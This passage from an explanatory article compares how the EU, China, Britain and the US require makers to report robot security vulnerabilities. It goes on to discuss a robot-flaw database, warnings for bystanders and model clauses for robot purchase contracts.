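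Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the reporting duties also cover products already on the market. These duties continue after the maker stops supporting a product, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, but the duty to handle vulnerabilities lasts only for the support period. A maker could therefore have to report attacks on an old robot whose vulnerabilities it no longer has to fix.

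Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies, including many robot start-ups, are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

### Does a tester's finding trigger a report?

The Act requires a maker to report a vulnerability only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission, so a tester's finding alone does not trigger a mandatory report. The Act's introductory text says that vulnerabilities discovered in good-faith testing "should not be subject to mandatory notification". For example, if a tester showed a maker that a stranger could steer its ward robots into patients, the maker would not have to tell an authority under this rule.

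Most of the robot cases from 2025 and 2026 would fall outside the duty for the same reason. Azdoufal, tokay0 and Makris were all researchers, and nobody has shown that criminals used the flaws they found. DJI's Romo comes closest to an exception, because the company said a handful of accesses might not have come from researchers. That suspicion would probably not trigger the duty today, but reliable evidence of one malicious access would.

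This limit is sensible because authorities would hold a much larger collection of usable attacks if every finding reached them before a fix existed. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, from cyberresilienceact.eu, calls even the present system's registry of unfixed weaknesses an extraordinary target. For security reasons, national teams can delay passing a report to other countries, including when coordinated disclosure is under way.

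Still, the rule is a poor fit for robots, because the first reliable evidence that someone has exploited a flaw in a heavy machine may be an injury. A duty to report unexploited flaws that could seriously injure someone would add far fewer records than a duty to report every flaw.

Testers can bring in the authorities in two ways. If they see signs of real attacks, they can send the maker a dated written notice. Addleshaw Goddard explains that the maker's reporting deadline runs from when it learns of the attacks, which can be through a customer complaint or a media report. Testers can also voluntarily report any vulnerability, exploited or not, to a national response team or ENISA. If they report an exploited one, the national team must inform the maker without undue delay.

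The Act gives voluntary reporters some protection. The authorities must keep reporters' information confidential, and the "mere act of notification" may not increase a reporter's liability. That could help a tester whose vendor forbids reports to "any third party", as Boston Dynamics does. But the Act does not expressly cancel such terms, so a cautious tester would still ask the vendor for an exception in advance.

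### What users hear, and when a disclosure policy becomes compulsory

Once a maker knows of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, it must inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users, and tell them about any measures they need to take. If the maker doesn't do this in time, a national response team may inform users itself. For a severe incident, the team can also warn the public or order the maker to do so.

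The duty to have a coordinated disclosure policy applies from 11 December 2027, along with most of the Act. AgiBot published its policy more than a year before that date. Several other duties that start then would have helped in earlier cases:

- Makers must give users a single point of contact that does not rely only on automated tools. Finisterre had to write to 13 addresses at Unitree.
- Makers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, and state the end date at the time of purchase.
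- A maker that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. An AI model inside a robot probably counts as one, so a robot maker could no longer keep such a flaw from its model supplier.

These duties generally don't apply to robots that makers place on the market before that date, unless the makers substantially modify them later. The reporting rules cover a robot that a hospital buys now, but the law doesn't require the maker to support it for five years.

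Amendments have so far not changed the reporting stages. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records a provision, in force since 2 August 2026, that links the EU's AI Act to compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act. A separate proposal, summarised in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, would create one entry point for incident reports under several EU laws. BILL, a legislation tracker, lists the proposal's latest stage as negotiations between the EU institutions, dated 7 October 2026. If the proposal passes, makers may have to file their reports somewhere else.

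### China's two-day rule

China's rules go much further. The Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, in force since 1 September 2021, require a maker to report a vulnerability to a platform of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The report includes the product, the affected versions, the technical features of the flaw and the harm it could do.

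A tester in Canada or Germany who reports a flaw to Unitree should therefore assume that a Chinese ministry will soon know about it. The ministry could learn of the flaw months before any European authority, which might never hear of it if nobody exploits it. Critics fear that the Chinese state could use unfixed vulnerabilities for espionage. The rules don't prove that it does, but a tester who finds a way into robots that a European police force uses has good reason to consider that risk before sending a working exploit.

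The rules restrict testers in China directly:

- They may not publish a vulnerability before the maker provides a fix, unless they assess the need with the maker and report to the ministry and the police ministry first.
- They may not publish tools made for exploiting it, or exaggerate the danger.
- They may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's own maker.

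That last rule would stop a Chinese security company such as Darknavy from privately warning a hospital in Madrid about an unpublished flaw in the hospital's G1. The company could tell Unitree and wait. When affected users need to install an update, the maker has to tell them about the risk and the remedy. In this respect the Chinese rules protect users more than the EU's do, because they entitle users to the information before an attack.

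The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had reported the flaw in late 2021 to the American foundation that maintains Log4j.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's product security law, in force since 29 April 2024, covers connected consumer products, which should include most household robots. Makers must publish a contact for security reports and state when people who report a problem will get an acknowledgement and progress updates. They must also publish how long they will provide security updates. The law sets no minimum for that period, and it does not require makers to report vulnerabilities to an authority.

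It also bans universal default passwords. The ban seems to cover the administrator password that all Yarbo's robots shared. But the definition of a password excludes cryptographic keys, so the ban might miss much of what made UniPwn possible.

American reporting rules depend on the type of machine. Makers of connected medical devices, such as surgical robots, must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for handling vulnerabilities, including coordinated disclosure, when they seek approval. Device makers must also generally report to the agency within ten working days of starting a correction to reduce a risk to health. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA offers to waive that report if nobody has come to serious harm and the maker takes part in an information-sharing group, tells customers within 30 days and fixes the problem within 60.

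This is a good model for robots in general, because customers learn of the danger while the maker is still working on the fix. But a robot that only delivers meals and linen is probably not a medical device, so Aethon's customers could not count on such a warning.

Vehicle makers must notify the federal road safety agency within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists, even if it has hurt no one, and then notify owners within 60 days. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep on a motorway while a journalist was driving it. Their demonstration led Fiat Chrysler to recall about 1.4 million vehicles. The Cyber Resilience Act would not require the kind of warning that owners received.

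A humanoid sold for the home is a consumer product, not a motor vehicle. Companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. A software flaw that lets a stranger drive a robot mower over someone could well be such a defect.

| Rules | Must the maker tell an authority about an unexploited flaw? | Must it tell users before an attack? |
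|---|---|---|
| EU, Cyber Resilience Act | No | Not under the reporting rules |
| China, 2021 rules | Yes, within two days | Yes, if they need to update or take similar action |
| Britain, product security law | No | No |
| US, medical devices | Sometimes, depending on the risk and the correction | The FDA encourages it within 30 days |
| US, road vehicles | Yes, if it is a safety defect | Yes, within 60 days of telling the agency |
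| US, consumer products | Yes, if it could be a substantial hazard | Depends on the recall or other remedy |

### How often operators have no fix

The Robotic Hacking Community's database gives a rough idea of how often operators have to manage without a fix. It collects publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the results of its first analysis, which used data up to 16 November.

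| Measure | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All assessed records: attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| All assessed records: attacker must touch the hardware | 8 of 1,134 | 0.7% |
| Robots: confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| AI software: confirmed evidence of a fix | Not reported | 90% |
| Robots: possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

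The database includes only flaws that someone has found and disclosed, so robots that testers can't obtain will be scarce in it. The gap between robots and AI software may also be smaller than it looks. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can see a repair, but a robot maker can fix a flaw without announcing it, and the database would then contain no confirmed evidence of the fix.

The figures also don't show how many dangerous flaws remain open. Of the robot records, 81 have possible serious safety effects and 128 have no confirmed fix, but the overlap could be anything from none to all 81. If danger and repair were unrelated, the overlap would be about 41. An operator would find the actual overlap more useful than either total.

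VicOne helped build the database. Its *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the community "vendor-neutral" and says the company also supports it. According to the listing on CTFtime, a site for hacking competitions, the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 organise the community's Robotic Hacking Village.

VicOne also sells robot security, so it gains if buyers think robots are insecure. This conflict of interest matters little for whether an attack works over a network, because others can check that from the public record. The community's own safety ratings involve more judgement.

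### People who never bought the robot

None of these laws gives a passer-by a general right to know that a nearby robot has a dangerous flaw. EU data protection law comes closest, because the organisation responsible for people's personal data must normally tell them if a breach puts that data at high risk. A hospital visitor could be entitled to know that a robot had leaked their picture, but would have no general right to know that a flaw lets a stranger drive the robot into them.

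Ordinary negligence and workplace safety law may still require the operator to act. Action usually helps bystanders more than a notice would, because they can't install an update. An attacker could switch off the HOBOT window cleaner's suction from 70 metres away, according to IOActive (2026). The owner can protect people on the pavement below, who will not have read any advisory, by fencing off the pavement or no longer using the robot above it.

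A permanent sign on the robot would help with flaws that nobody has found yet. It could name the operator, give a telephone number that someone answers, and show how to stop the machine. A humanoid may fall on the person who presses the stop button, so the better instruction may be to move away and call the number.

Staff who work near the robot every day should get more than a sign, because they may be the first to notice odd behaviour. They should know what a hijacked robot might do and have authority to stop it without asking a manager.

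### Clauses for a purchase contract

A household has to accept the maker's standard terms, but a hospital, police force or warehouse chain can often negotiate. The best time is before ordering, when the vendor still wants the sale. Smaller operators could jointly ask for the same clauses.

A right to commission tests needs explicit wording because standard terms often ban the work testers do. *Small Wonder* (2021), a paper on planned obsolescence in robotics, lists ways makers can shorten a product's useful life, including legally banning access to its internals, withholding manuals and making it impossible to fix newer models with older parts. Bans on access can also hide security flaws from the organisation using the product.

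The contract should also cover the emergency stop. GCVE (2020) describes a robot whose safety controller had a default password that was easy to find in manuals. An attacker could use it to upload a changed program and disable the emergency stop meant to trigger when an object came too close. Navigation continued normally, so staff might not have noticed until the robot failed to stop.

Early notice is also of little use if the operator can't afford to act on it. A warehouse operator who loses money every hour the robots stand still will be tempted to keep them running. If the vendor shares the cost of the stoppage, the operator can switch the robots off sooner, and the vendor has another reason to fix the problem quickly.

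The periods in the terms below are shorter than most vendors offer now, but a company that already has to meet the EU's deadline should be able to manage the 24-hour one.

| Term | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Urgent notice | The vendor tells the operator within 24 hours of learning that someone has exploited a vulnerability in this model, or that a flaw in it has injured anyone anywhere. |
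| Early notice | The vendor tells the operator within seven days of confirming a flaw that could injure someone, even if there is no fix. The notice gives interim measures. |
| Confidentiality | The operator keeps technical details secret until publication. It may always warn staff, visitors and authorities of a danger. |
| Contacts | Each side names a security contact and a deputy, and one of them is reachable at any hour. |
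| Support life | The vendor provides free security updates for at least five years from delivery, and for as long as any lease lasts. It gives 12 months' notice before support ends. |
| Right to commission tests | The operator may have the robot tested once a year and after any major update. The ban on reverse engineering does not apply to these tests. |
| Test findings | Testers may report to the vendor, its suppliers and a coordinator. They may publish 120 days after the first report. |
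| Suppliers | The vendor provides a separate test copy of its cloud service and obtains any permission needed from the AI model's supplier. |
| Emergency shutdown | The robot has a physical stop that works without the app, the network or the main computer. Both sides test it at delivery, and the operator tests it every month. |
| Remote shutdown | The vendor disables a robot remotely only to prevent harm. It telephones the operator first if time allows, and brings the robot to a stable position before cutting power. |
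| Cost of stoppages | If a dangerous flaw keeps the robot out of use for more than five days, rent stops or the vendor supplies a safe replacement. |
| Exit | If the flaw remains unfixed after 120 days, the operator may return the robot for a refund that reflects its age. |
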